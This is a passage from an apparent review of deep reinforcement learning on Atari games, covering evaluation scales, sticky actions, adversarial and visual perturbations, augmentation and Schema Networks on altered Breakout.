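All the agents above derive their policy from Q-values. In a policy-gradient agent, the network outputs a probability for each action. Most such agents also train a critic, which estimates V(s), the return to expect from the current state. The advantage of an action, A(s, a), is the amount by which it turns out better than the critic's estimate. Training moves the network's weights in the direction

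E[ ∇ log π(a | s) · A(s, a) ]

where ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of action a. In words, the update makes an action more likely if it went better than expected and less likely if it went worse. A3C, introduced in 2016, plays many copies of a game in parallel, which gives it varied data without a replay memory. PPO (2017) uses each batch of play for several updates and limits how far they can move the policy. With a limit of 10%, an action that had a probability of 0.50 during play earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.55. IMPALA (2018) collects play on many machines and sends it to a central learner. The learner's policy has usually changed by the time the data arrive, so IMPALA gives less weight to actions that its current policy has become less likely to choose.

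A3C's median score from human starts was 116%, close to Double DQN's. PPO and IMPALA became common choices in later tests on altered games. Policy-gradient methods are still developing too. In *Relative Value Learning*, Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026) observed that adding the same amount to every state's value leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. They trained PPO's critic to predict only the differences in value between states, and this version was competitive with standard PPO on 49 games.

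### Above the human reference on all 57 games

By 2019 the best median scores were far above 100%, but in some games every agent still fell short of the human reference. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that R2D2, a distributed descendant of DQN with a memory, beat that reference in 52 games, and MuZero, a model-based agent, in 51. In the remaining games these agents often learned nothing.

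The failures had two main causes: some rewards were hard to find, and others came long after the actions that affected them. In Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, an agent may have to take hundreds of actions before it finds its first reward. In Skiing, the reward comes only at the end of the run and depends on the total time, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so the agent has to connect it with turns made much earlier. With the usual discount factor of 0.99, a reward that comes 1,000 choices (a little over a minute) later counts for only 0.00004 of its value.

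Agent57 learns a family of 32 policies with shared networks. Policy j maximises its own mixture of the game's reward and a bonus for novelty:

total reward = game reward + βⱼ × novelty bonus

The bonus is high when a screen differs from those the agent has seen earlier in the same game, and it is multiplied by a factor between 1 and 5 if the screen is also new to training as a whole. Entering an unfamiliar room therefore earns a bonus even when the score does not change. A policy explores if its β is large and plays for points if its β is near zero. Each policy also has its own discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.9999. At 0.9999, a reward 1,000 decisions later keeps about 90% of its value.

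This design built on an earlier agent, Never Give Up, which spent equal time on all its policies. Agent57 adds a controller that chooses among the 32 policies at the start of each game. It usually picks the one that has recently brought the highest scores, but sometimes tries others. Agent57 also uses separate networks to estimate future points and future novelty, because learning both in one network was unstable when they differed in size or frequency.

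Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to exceed the human reference on all 57 games. Like DQN, it trained separately on each game with one common set of settings. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reports that Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the reference on every game. At the console's speed, that is about 41 years of continuous play, whereas the human tester had practised for about two hours.

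Kapturowski and colleagues reduced the requirement to 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play, with a successor named MEME. MEME trains all 32 of its policies on each stretch of play, whereas Agent57 trained only the policy that had produced it. MEME also computes its targets with the main network, so that new information spreads sooner. To keep this stable, it skips an update if the estimate is already far from the target network's and the update would push it further away. The reduction ranged from 9-fold in Road Runner to 721-fold in Skiing.

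Other researchers fixed the amount of play in advance. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 choices, or 400,000 frames, which is just under two hours of play. Schwarzer and colleagues' BBF (*Bigger, Better, Faster*, 2023) was tested on the benchmark's 26 games, and the average of the middle half of its results was slightly above the human reference. BBF used a much larger network than DQN and updated it many more times per frame. It showed that, on some games, these agents don't need far more practice than a person. Kapturowski and colleagues objected that such a small limit encourages researchers to focus on games where exploration is easy, and probably prevents meaningful learning in the hardest ones.

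Recent work on DQN's descendants has emphasized controlled comparisons more than record scores. The 2026 method of Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues adds a final layer with no weights. In the usual setting, this layer adds the sum of the network's outputs to each output, so outputs of 3 and 1 for two actions become Q-values of 7 and 5. An update for one action therefore shifts the values of all actions, as in a dueling network. Over 57 games with five training runs each, DQN with this layer reached plain DQN's best overall score in 40% of the training time. It reduced overestimation in every game. A dueling network with an added penalty on large values did even better, but it needs extra weights.

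### Which human, and which average

Agent57 beat one set of reference scores, and its developers acknowledged that these may understate what people can do. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) compared the usual reference, a human tester's scores, with the world records for 58 games. With the tester's score set at 100%, the world records had a median of about 4,400% and Rainbow had a median of roughly 200%. Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.2% when the world record was set at 100% instead, and it beat the record in two games.

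Both scales are valid, but they support different claims. The tester had two hours with each game, so the ordinary scale shows whether an agent plays better than a capable newcomer. A world record is the best result among everyone who competed, some of whom played for hours at a stretch. "Superhuman" suggests that an agent beats the world record, and the evidence for that in 2019 was weak. Toromanoff and colleagues made their comparison before Agent57 appeared, so it does not show how that agent would compare with the records.

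Time limits also affect scores, since most evaluations end a game after 5 or 30 minutes. In Atlantis and Enduro a good agent never loses, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed and can be six times higher under the longer limit. Several leading agents had almost identical scores in Atlantis because they all ran out of time. In the 2019 tests, Rainbow's median on the world-record scale was 2.83% with no time limit, compared with 2.35% at five minutes, and it beat three records instead of none.

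Even a correct score may not describe the play well. In Asterix the counter returns to zero at a million points, so the recorded scores of Toromanoff and colleagues' agent jumped about between zero and a million even though it played almost perfectly. In Bank Heist the agent found a bonus that reappears with each change of level and collected it repeatedly until time ran out. In Bowling it avoided strikes because training had capped each reward at 1, and knocking the pins down one by one earned more total training reward than a perfect game.

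The choice of average matters as much as the choice of human. These are DQN's normalised scores in eight games, from the results that van Hasselt and colleagues list:

- Montezuma's Revenge 0%, Private Eye 3%, Ms. Pac-Man 13%, Alien 43%
- Freeway 102%, Kangaroo 224%, Breakout 1,327%, Boxing 1,708%

Their mean is 427% and their median is 73%. The interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, is 96%. The same agent could therefore be called four times as good as the human, clearly worse, or about equal. Using 12.1 instead of 4.3 as the human score in Boxing lowers the mean to 289% but does not change the median or the interquartile mean.

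Agarwal, Schwarzer and Castro (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended the interquartile mean because it is less sensitive to chance than the median and less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean. Their main criticism was that researchers compared single numbers from a handful of training runs and ignored the uncertainty. They recommended reporting confidence intervals and plotting the whole range of results. Scores can vary widely between runs. When Machado and colleagues trained DQN five times on Asterix, the final scores averaged 2,867 with a standard deviation of 1,355.

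However, the interquartile mean can miss improvements. In the example, DQN's score in Montezuma's Revenge could rise from 0% to 13% without changing it. Kapturowski and colleagues raised a similar objection to the mean and median, arguing that they are poor measures of generality because both can be very high for an agent that fails completely in a few games. A count of games above the human reference reveals such failures but doesn't distinguish 101% from 1,000%. Evaluating an agent that is supposed to be general therefore requires at least the count and an average.

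Published scores for the same algorithm can also differ widely. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) gives medians over 53 games of 231% for the original Rainbow and 146% for the version in Google's Dopamine software. Dopamine's version leaves out some of Rainbow's six components and follows stricter test rules, so the two scores don't show how much each difference contributed. Testing on fewer games saves computing time but can give inaccurate estimates. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) used a published formula to predict an agent's median over 60 games from a small selection, and the prediction did not match the true median.

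### The Brute and sticky actions

There was also a more basic doubt about whether the agents were reacting to the game at all. The Atari 2600 has no source of random numbers, so in the original ALE the same moves always produced the same game.

Some of ALE's developers wrote a program named the Brute to exploit this. It records the actions it has tried, and the screens and rewards that followed, as a branching tree. Since nothing is random, one visit to a branch is enough to determine its exact value. The Brute replays the best sequence it has found and occasionally makes a random change to look for a better one. It does not generalize between similar screens, and what it learns about a position applies only when it reaches that position by the same moves. Even so, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games in a 2015 evaluation.

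Researchers had already tried to discourage memorisation by varying the start of the game, as DQN's evaluation did with idle actions. According to Machado and colleagues, idle actions have no effect in Freeway, and methods like the Brute still perform well because the rest of the game remains predictable. A program can learn a separate sequence of actions for each starting point.

Human starts place the agent in more varied situations. DQN's median score on 49 games fell from 93.5% with idle starts to 47.5% with human starts, while Double DQN's fell from 114.7% to 88.4%. Van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that Double DQN had learned something more robust than a fixed sequence of actions. The two tests also had different time limits, so the starting points may not fully explain the drops. Machado and colleagues also pointed out that someone has to choose the starting points, that scores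 from different points are not comparable, and that the game is still deterministic after it begins.

Another option is to replace some of the agent's actions with random ones. This can be too harsh in a game like Q*bert, where one wrong hop sends the character off the edge of a pyramid. Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions as a milder disturbance. On each frame, the emulator carries out

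- the action the agent has chosen, with probability 0.75
- the action it carried out on the previous frame, with probability 0.25

DQN chooses an action for four frames at a time. When it switches actions, the new one starts at once in 75% of cases and one frame late in about 19%. Only once in 256 times does the emulator fail to apply it in any of the four frames. The average delay is a third of a frame, or less than six thousandths of a second. A person would hardly notice, but a memorised sequence soon fails. Once a jump comes a frame late, the objects are in slightly different places, and the remaining moves no longer match their positions.

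Machado and colleagues trained the Brute, DQN and the linear learner of Liang and colleagues for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions. These are the average scores over the last 100 games of training:

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | Linear, normal | Linear, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
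| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic emulator, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it lost 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders. DQN lost 11% in Asterix, and its score changed by no more than 3% in the other four games. Breakout, Gopher and Pong were the only games of the 60 in which Machado and colleagues found lower scores for DQN and the linear learner than earlier studies had reported. These results are good evidence that DQN's success did not come from memorised sequences.

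When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under the rules of Machado and colleagues, its median on the world-record scale was 2.61%, down from the published 4.20%. The drop was almost as large as the gap between DQN and Rainbow under equal rules. Sticky actions were one of several differences between the two evaluations. The retrained agent also received no signal when it lost a life, and it had to choose among all 18 actions even in games that use fewer. Its score was an average over games played during training, while the published score came from the best version saved during training. Toromanoff and colleagues also used their own implementation and, for most games, a single training run. Their experiment shows that the evaluation rules matter, but not how much of the drop comes from sticky actions.

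Sticky actions have since become common. *Beyond The Rainbow* used them, and so did Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues in their 2026 comparison.

### What sticky actions leave unchanged

To score well with sticky actions, an agent must respond to where the chicken is now, not to where it planned for the chicken to be. Engineers call this closed-loop control. Any useful policy needs it, but the Brute uses open-loop control, which follows a plan without responding to the current state of the game.

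However, the recommended procedure uses sticky actions in both training and testing, so the test involves no distribution shift. Sticky actions would be new only to an agent that had trained without them. During training, the delays lead the agent to many slightly different positions, and it has millions of frames to learn to recover from them.

Sticky actions also leave the game itself unchanged. In Freeway, the cars keep their colours, lanes and speeds, and each crossing still earns a point. The linear learner, whose features depend on exact colours, averaged 31.8 crossings with sticky actions, slightly more than DQN. An agent can therefore pass this test while depending on details irrelevant to crossing a road. The version of ALE that introduced sticky actions also gave researchers access to the games' built-in modes, which in Freeway change the traffic.

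## Changing only the picture, from 2017

Sticky actions disturb the timing of an agent's moves but don't change the image. From 2017, several groups of researchers instead altered only the image that reaches the network and kept the game's rules, dynamics and rewards the same. The best action in each state therefore stays the same, so a policy that tracks the ball or the cars has nothing new to learn, provided the altered image still shows them.

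### Perturbations computed from the network

Computer vision researchers had already found that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a photograph can make an image classifier mislabel it, and they called the altered images adversarial examples. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tried the same attack on agents playing Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN, A3C and TRPO, a policy-gradient method that preceded PPO. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies, kept up to three of the best and averaged scores over ten games.

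The attack computes, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would weaken the agent's preference for its chosen action. It then moves each pixel by a small amount ε in that direction. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. An ordinary 8-bit image has brightness steps of about 0.004, so rounding to 8 bits removes a change this small. Because the change is too small for an ordinary screen to display, let alone for a person to see, an attacker would have to alter the network's input directly.

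Huang and colleagues also concentrated the same total change on a few pixels, which made it visible and harmed the agents' play even more. In one Pong example, the most harmful change was a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball, a mistake a person might also make.

DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Perturbations computed for one policy also lowered the scores of others, including policies trained with a different algorithm, though the effect was usually weaker. An attacker therefore doesn't need the target network's weights. Kos and Song (2017) independently found in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* that small perturbations fooled A3C agents in Pong. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes later evidence that policies trained on different games are sensitive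 to similar perturbations.

### Why a small change can reverse a decision

The effect of a tiny change per pixel can be large because there are so many pixels. Suppose that the gap between the Q-values of the best two actions is a weighted sum of the n numbers in the input:

gap = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If an attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by ε and raises every input that has a negative weight by ε, all the effects point the same way, and the gap shrinks by

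ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

DQN's input has 28,224 numbers. If every weight had a size of 0.01 (an invented figure), an ε of 0.001 would shrink the gap by about 0.28. In the Seaquest agent mentioned earlier, the average gap between the best two actions was 0.04, so a drop of 0.28 would usually reverse their order. Random changes of 0.001 to each input number would mostly cancel out, typically moving the gap by about 0.0017, or 168 times less.

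Huang and colleagues note that a deep network often behaves like a weighted sum over surprisingly large regions of its input. When two actions have nearly equal values, choosing the worse one once does little harm. But the attack alters every frame, so the agent can make many wrong choices in a row.

### Added shapes and shifted pixels

A computed perturbation is close to a worst case, so a policy that fails against it could still cope with ordinary changes. Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, tested simple additions to Breakout. Their A3C agent scored 302 in the ordinary game. They then drew one extra element on the screen and tested the same policy without further training. In a second test, a separate network first redrew each frame in the style of the original game.

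| Added element | Altered frames | Redrawn frames |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle the size of a brick | 3 | 362 |
| Square that moves every 1,000 steps | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines on the left side | 0 | 338 |

Random play scores about 2 in Breakout, so the agent had lost all its skill. The second column of scores shows that the policy could still move the paddle well once it received familiar pictures, so the problem was its failure to recognise the situation. Gamrian and Goldberg did not retrain the policy, but they trained the redrawing network on frames from both the original and altered games, and used the score in the altered game to choose among versions of the network. The green lines also hid part of the ball in some frames, which made that variant slightly harder to play.

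Gamrian and Goldberg also tried fine-tuning, in which a trained network continues to learn on the altered game. They froze, retrained or reset different layers and trained for 60 million frames. At best, the fine-tuned networks needed as much training as a new network did, even though the game's rules were identical. With the added rectangle, new networks reliably scored over 300, while the pre-trained ones struggled to pass 200.

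DQN had a similar result on Pong. According to *Transferring Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Objective and Augmentation* (2018), a trained agent scored −15.9 when the picture contained random noise and −20.9, no better than random play, when the colours were inverted.

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, compared such everyday changes with computed ones. The agents used Double DQN with prioritised replay, and the measure was

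impact = (original score − altered score) / (original score − lowest possible score)

An impact of 100% means the agent got the worst possible score. The first row gives the results of a computed attack. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Change | Bank Heist | James Bond | Pong | River Raid | Time Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed perturbation | 98% | 45% | 100% | 93% | 57% |
| Brightness and contrast | 97% | 91% | 100% | 95% | 66% |
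| Blur | 98% | 64% | 100% | 95% | 59% |
| Rotation | 100% | 64% | 99% | 94% | 58% |
| Shift | 99% | 87% | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The rotation in Bank Heist was only 1.4 degrees, and the shift in James Bond was a single pixel in one direction. A plausible reason that a one-pixel shift affects DQN is that its first filters move four pixels at a time, so the shift changes the content of every patch they process.

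The table is less clear about whether ordinary changes are worse than computed ones. The James Bond results varied a lot, with a standard error of 23 percentage points for the computed perturbation. Korkmaz also used a different strength for each game, so the changes are not a random sample of those a camera or screen might produce. Some of the changes are large. The River Raid setting multiplies each pixel's brightness by 2.4 and subtracts 275, which turns everything darker than about 115 (out of 255) black. The blur replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which can erase an object as small as Pong's ball. A person might also play worse in such cases.

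### Driving videos behind the game

Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the black background of 16 Atari games with videos of cars on the road. They trained PPO, A2C, DQN and ACKTR (another policy-gradient method) on the modified games. They used the same set of 840 videos for training and testing, so they tested whether an agent can *learn* to play in front of a busy background. Gamrian and Goldberg's test, by contrast, was zero-shot.

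The agents failed completely in some games and lost little in others. Zhang and colleagues also put random noise behind four of the games to test whether any unpredictable background would lower scores as much. Scores were generally highest with the black background, lower with noise and lowest with video. In Amidar, ACKTR and PPO did almost as well with noise as without it, but their scores dropped sharply with video. In Beam Rider, no algorithm found a good policy with noise or video. Video contains moving shapes, so it is harder to separate from the game's objects than noise that changes completely from frame to frame.

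*KAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark outside Atari, changes one visual feature at a time across 34 pairs of training and test settings. New backgrounds and lighting hurt performance the most, while changes to the look of the agent's character hurt it comparatively little.

### Observational overfitting

One explanation for these failures is that the network bases its actions on irrelevant parts of the picture. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) is named for this problem, in which an agent relies on visual features that correlated with reward in training but don't affect how the game works.

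Song and colleagues' main example is the console game Sonic the Hedgehog, in which the agent earned rewards for moving right. The timer counts up and the clouds drift left as Sonic advances, so both are good indicators of progress on a familiar level. An agent shown only the scoreboard and timer still reached the target reward in training. The scoreboard did mislead the agents, but covering the scoreboard and timer during training raised the average reward on 11 unseen levels by only about a tenth, from 1,052 to 1,141 for a network of DQN's type and from 1,130 to 1,250 for a larger one. The standard deviation between runs was about 40.

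Song and colleagues describe what the agent observes as

o = h( f(s), g(s) )

where f(s) is the part of the picture that means the same on every level, g(s) is the decoration, which differs between levels, and h combines the two. A toy case shows why training may not separate them. Suppose the right action is a number x, and during training both f and g equal x. The rule

action = αf + (1 − α)g

is then perfect for every value of α, so the reward gives no reason to prefer α = 1, the only rule that ignores the decoration. If a new level shifts g by 10, a policy with α = 0.6 is wrong by 4. For a simple linear problem, Song and colleagues proved that standard training from a random starting point leaves some weight on the decoration. Training on many levels helps because g then varies while f does not, but an agent that trains on one Atari game usually has only one set of decorations.

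This does not fully explain the Breakout failures. The rectangle that Gamrian and Goldberg added was absent from training, so the agent could not have learned to use it as a cue. It had just never had to ignore such an object. The bricks are a more likely cue, because they disappear as the score rises.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined the role of the bricks. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN (a variant of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns). They estimated how much each pixel contributed to a network's output and added up the contributions for each object. Early in training, the ball and paddle gained influence in all the agents. Later, the bricks accounted for about 60% of the total in DQN and QR-DQN, compared with about 20% in A2C and PPO.

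Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their score, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. New colours for the score display and the wall affected none of them. Estimates of pixel influence had predicted which agents would fail and which change would matter, although such estimates can be misinterpreted. It is also hard to generalise from a single test, since A2C coped with new brick colours but its close relative A3C scored almost nothing when Gamrian and Goldberg added a rectangle.

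### Whether the weakness belongs to all neural networks

For computed perturbations, these experiments largely show a weakness of neural networks in general, which are all sensitive to changes in their input, and say little about reinforcement learning itself. Huang and colleagues took their method from image classification, and the argument that many small changes add up does not involve rewards. Model-based agents have the same problem. *ARB4WM* (2026) tested four agents of the Dreamer family on 20 simulated control tasks, and they failed as the perturbations grew.

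The brick experiment is harder to dismiss this way. All four algorithms used the same network architecture, so the difference must have come from how the agents learned. Beylier and colleagues attribute it partly to replay memory. They tested each algorithm with its usual settings, so their comparison can't show that Q-learning itself is the cause.

Networks that do well in image classification have not solved the problem either. Song and colleagues trained a range of them on 100 levels of CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The networks scored between 9 and 10 in training and between 3 and 6.5 on new levels. Zhang and colleagues had agents uncover a picture piece by piece and name what it showed. When ResNet-18, a successful image classifier, replaced a small network, agents trained with A2C and ACKTR did much worse, though those trained with PPO held up on the two easier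 sets of pictures. These results suggest that learning from rewards adds difficulties. They don't measure how much, since new CoinRun levels also have new layouts and neither study tested a classifier and an agent on the same visual change.

A wrong move can also put an agent in a position it has rarely seen, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph is no worse placed to label the next. Even if all neural networks shared this weakness, a DQN agent would still be unable to play Breakout with repainted bricks.

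### Training on altered images

If the network fails because its training pictures were too uniform, an obvious remedy is to vary them. Adversarial training does this with computed perturbations. In one version, the algorithm adds a penalty whenever a small perturbation could make another action score higher than the preferred one. Korkmaz tested two such methods in Bank Heist and Pong, and the results show that protecting a policy against one kind of change can make it more vulnerable to another. Blurring the picture in Bank Heist had an impact of 0.3% with one of the methods, compared with 98% with ordinary training, but most other changes made all the agents fail. Brightening the picture by adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel made the adversarially trained policy collapse and barely affected the ordinary one.

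Data augmentation uses simpler changes. During training, the algorithm randomly crops, shifts, recolours or partly covers the images, so that the network learns to respond in the same way to different views of one situation. Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, applied the same change to all the frames in each input so that motion remained visible. They tested PPO on Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels with different layouts and appearances. These are average scores on unseen levels after training on 200 levels:

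| Game | No augmentation | Random crop | Colour changes | Small patch covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 4.3 | 6.7 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| StarPilot | 20.3 | 24.3 | 20.6 | 24.5 |
| Jumper | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.4 |

Cropping raised the BigFish score by more than half, while random colour changes cut it by about two thirds. No augmentation helped in Jumper, where the main difficulty is finding a way through new maps. In a version of CoinRun that tested agents on unseen visual themes, colour changes helped more than cropping. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also found that the best augmentation varied by game, with colour changes working best in Ninja and cropping in Dodgeball. In robot simulations, *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020) reports that randomising colours and textures prepared agents well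 for new colours but less well for video backgrounds. Designers therefore need some idea of what will change in order to choose a suitable augmentation.

Some changes to the picture also change the task. *rQdia* (2025) gives the example of an agent that earns a reward for moving right. If the image is upside down, "right" on the screen no longer matches the action that earned the reward. Colour can matter too, as in Ms. Pac-Man, where it shows whether a ghost is dangerous or edible.

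There is little evidence on whether augmentation protects Atari agents from changes to the picture. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) reports higher scores on the Atari 100k benchmark, but its agents played the unchanged games. The zero-shot comparisons in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) are on Procgen and robot control. The 2018 Pong study trained DQN with randomly inverted colours, and this agent then learned the noisy version of Pong faster than an ordinary pre-trained agent or a new one, but this tested further learning rather than zero-shot play.

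A newer approach alters the network's internal summary of the images instead of the images themselves. This summary is a list of numbers, z, that the rest of the network uses to choose an action. Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, first studied how a new appearance changes z. They trained an agent on a simple platform game with a fixed look and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which z varied most. New backgrounds, distracting figures and a new look for the player's character mostly moved z along these directions, but to values that were rare in training. The ten leading directions accounted for 85% to 96% of the shift in the average z.

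Their method therefore adds random noise along these directions during training:

ẑ = z + Σᵢ pᵢ √λᵢ εᵢ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is one of the leading directions, λᵢ is the variance of z along it, εᵢ is a random number from a standard normal distribution, and pᵢ sets the strength. With pᵢ = 0.9, the typical disturbance is 0.9 times the usual variation in that direction. This trains the part of the network that chooses actions to tolerate unusual values of z. Noise spread equally over all directions made performance worse.

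The method raised returns by up to 20% over PPO on the researchers' own platform game. It also beat plain PPO on all five Procgen games they tried, although they chose the best strength separately for each game. In a simulated task where a robot opens a door, the average reward under altered visuals was about 20 with the method and 13 without it. Zelezetsky and colleagues did not test the method on Atari, but they did try inverted colours, the change that reduced DQN to the level of random play in Pong. Inverting the colours moved z in directions that had mattered little in training, and the method still helped, but by less.

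## Changing the game itself: Breakout, Amidar and the Atari mode switches, 2017 to 2018

In 2017 and 2018, three groups changed the games themselves rather than only the picture, by raising the paddle, filling in part of a maze or putting faster cars on the road. An agent that recognises every object can still fail such a test, because the moves it learned may no longer work. The results therefore give more evidence of whether an agent has learned how its game works, but they are harder to interpret, since a low score may only mean that the altered game is more difficult.

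### Breakout with a new layout

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained A3C agents on Breakout and tested them on rearranged versions of it. The researchers worked at Vicarious, an AI company in California, and wrote their own copy of the game so that they could alter it. Four of their variants were:

- **Offset paddle.** The paddle sits a few pixels higher.
- **Middle wall.** A wall stands in the middle of the screen, and the agent has to aim around it to hit the bricks.
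- **Random target.** A group of bricks vanishes when the ball hits any of them, then reappears somewhere else.
- **Juggling.** There are no bricks. The game launches three balls in such a way that a perfect player could keep them all in the air.

In all of them the ball moves and bounces as before, and the same events earn or lose points. A player who understood those rules would only have to apply them to a new layout.

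Kansky and colleagues compared A3C with a model-based program of their own, the Schema Network. A schema is a small rule of cause and effect. One example is that the paddle moves left if the action is "left" and the space to its left is empty. Other schemas predict rewards. Each rule needs all its conditions to hold, and an event happens if at least one rule predicts it:

event at the next step = (A₁ and B₁ and …) or (A₂ and B₂ and …) or …

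The conditions refer to an object and its close neighbours, wherever they are on the screen, so the rule for moving the paddle applies at any height.

To learn the rules, a Schema Network searches its records of play for a set of conditions that has never predicted an event that didn't happen and that predicts as many real events as possible. It drops any condition it doesn't need, then repeats the search for events that no rule yet predicts. To choose its moves, it uses the rules to look ahead for rewards it might be able to reach, picks the earliest one and works backwards to find actions that lead there. If no sequence of actions works, it tries the next reward. It also looks for ways to avoid losing points. Because it works out new moves from its rules for each layout, it has no fixed policy that could go out of date.

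The A3C agents trained on 200,000 frames of standard Breakout, and the Schema Networks on 100,000 frames of a smaller version. Neither trained on the variants. These are average scores per game, with standard deviations:

| Agent | Standard | Offset paddle | Middle wall | Random target | Juggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, image only | not given | 0.6 ± 20.1 | 9.6 ± 17.4 | 6.8 ± 5.0 | −39.4 ± 14.6 |
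| A3C, image and objects | not given | 11.1 ± 17.4 | 8.0 ± 14.6 | 6.9 ± 6.2 | −17.5 ± 17.4 |
| Schema Network | 36.3 ± 6.2 | 41.4 ± 6.3 | 35.2 ± 12.2 | 21.4 ± 5.0 | −0.1 ± 0.3 |

Schema Networks did about as well with a raised paddle or an extra wall as in the standard game, and they rarely dropped a ball in the juggling test. The A3C agents did far worse on every variant. Their result with the raised paddle is the most striking, because the strategy of moving under the ball needs no change.

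The table lacks A3C's score in the standard game, so readers cannot calculate how far its score fell. Vicarious' *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), a blog post about the work, states that A3C had reached expert scores in the standard game, but gives no figure. The A3C results are also averages of the best two training runs out of five, while the Schema Network results average all five. That choice favours A3C, so it cannot explain A3C's lower scores, but it hides how often A3C's training went badly. A3C's scores also vary widely. In the juggling test, the Schema Networks led the better A3C agents by 17.4 points, almost exactly one standard deviation of A3C's scores.

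A more important difference is that Schema Networks received a list of every pixel of every object, each with a label such as "ball" or a particular part of the paddle, so they did not have to interpret the picture. Kansky and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by giving one set of A3C agents 34 extra image layers that marked the bricks, balls, walls and parts of the paddle. These helped with the offset paddle and with juggling, but made almost no difference with the middle wall or the random target. Most of the gap must therefore come from something else, but the experiment cannot show whether that is the form of the rules, the planning or both, because A3C had neither.

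The choice of variants also suited the Schema Network, because its rules stayed true in all of them. If a variant had changed how the ball bounces, the network's predictions would have been wrong until it learned the new rules.

Another test examined whether the agents had learned which bricks earned points. In training, bricks of six colours each added a point and bricks of two colours each subtracted one, and all were placed at random. In the test, the good bricks filled one half of the wall and the bad bricks the other half. Schema Networks scored 5.8, A3C with object layers 1.6 and A3C with the image alone −3.8. Kansky and colleagues concluded that Schema Networks aimed for the good half and that A3C had no preference. This evidence is weaker than that from the first test, because the lead of 4.2 points over the better A3C agents is smaller than the standard deviation of either group.

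The blog post also reports results from a rebuilt Space Invaders. When Vicarious placed the bunkers 3% higher, A3C's average score fell from 44.2 in the original game to 34.5, while the Schema Network's went from 46.5 to 45.4. A3C's 22% drop is notable for such a small change, but far from a collapse. With only one alien left on the screen, A3C scored 6.9 and random play scored 7.5, so that version is a weak test of skill.

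Gorodetskiy, Shlychkova and Panov (2020) repeated part of the Breakout result in *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained their own version of the method on Breakout with one ball, and it achieved a similar average score with two balls without further training. Like the original, it received the object type of every pixel. It often failed to clear the wall, because once few bricks were left it could not look far enough ahead to find the next reward. Gorodetskiy and colleagues compared it with DQN only in the standard game, so their test supports the claim about schemas but does not show how model-free agents cope with a second ball.

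The method for learning schemas assumes that the same situation always leads to the same outcome. Sticky actions would constantly break this assumption, and Kansky and colleagues used versions of Breakout in which objects move and collide without randomness. In Space Invaders, where the enemies act partly at random, Vicarious filtered out unpredictable events so that the program could learn the rules. Vicarious argued that sticky actions were unnecessary because they exist to catch memorised sequences, which its variants had already ruled out. This answer is fair for the Schema Network but incomplete for A3C, since an agent whose moves always take effect on time may come to rely on exact timing.

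### Amidar and positions that play cannot reach

Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The player walks along a grid of lines and scores by tracing each segment for the first time. Five enemies patrol the grid, and touching one ends the game. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) built a close copy called Intervenidar. They could change one detail at a time by setting the position of the player, any enemy or any of the 88 segments.

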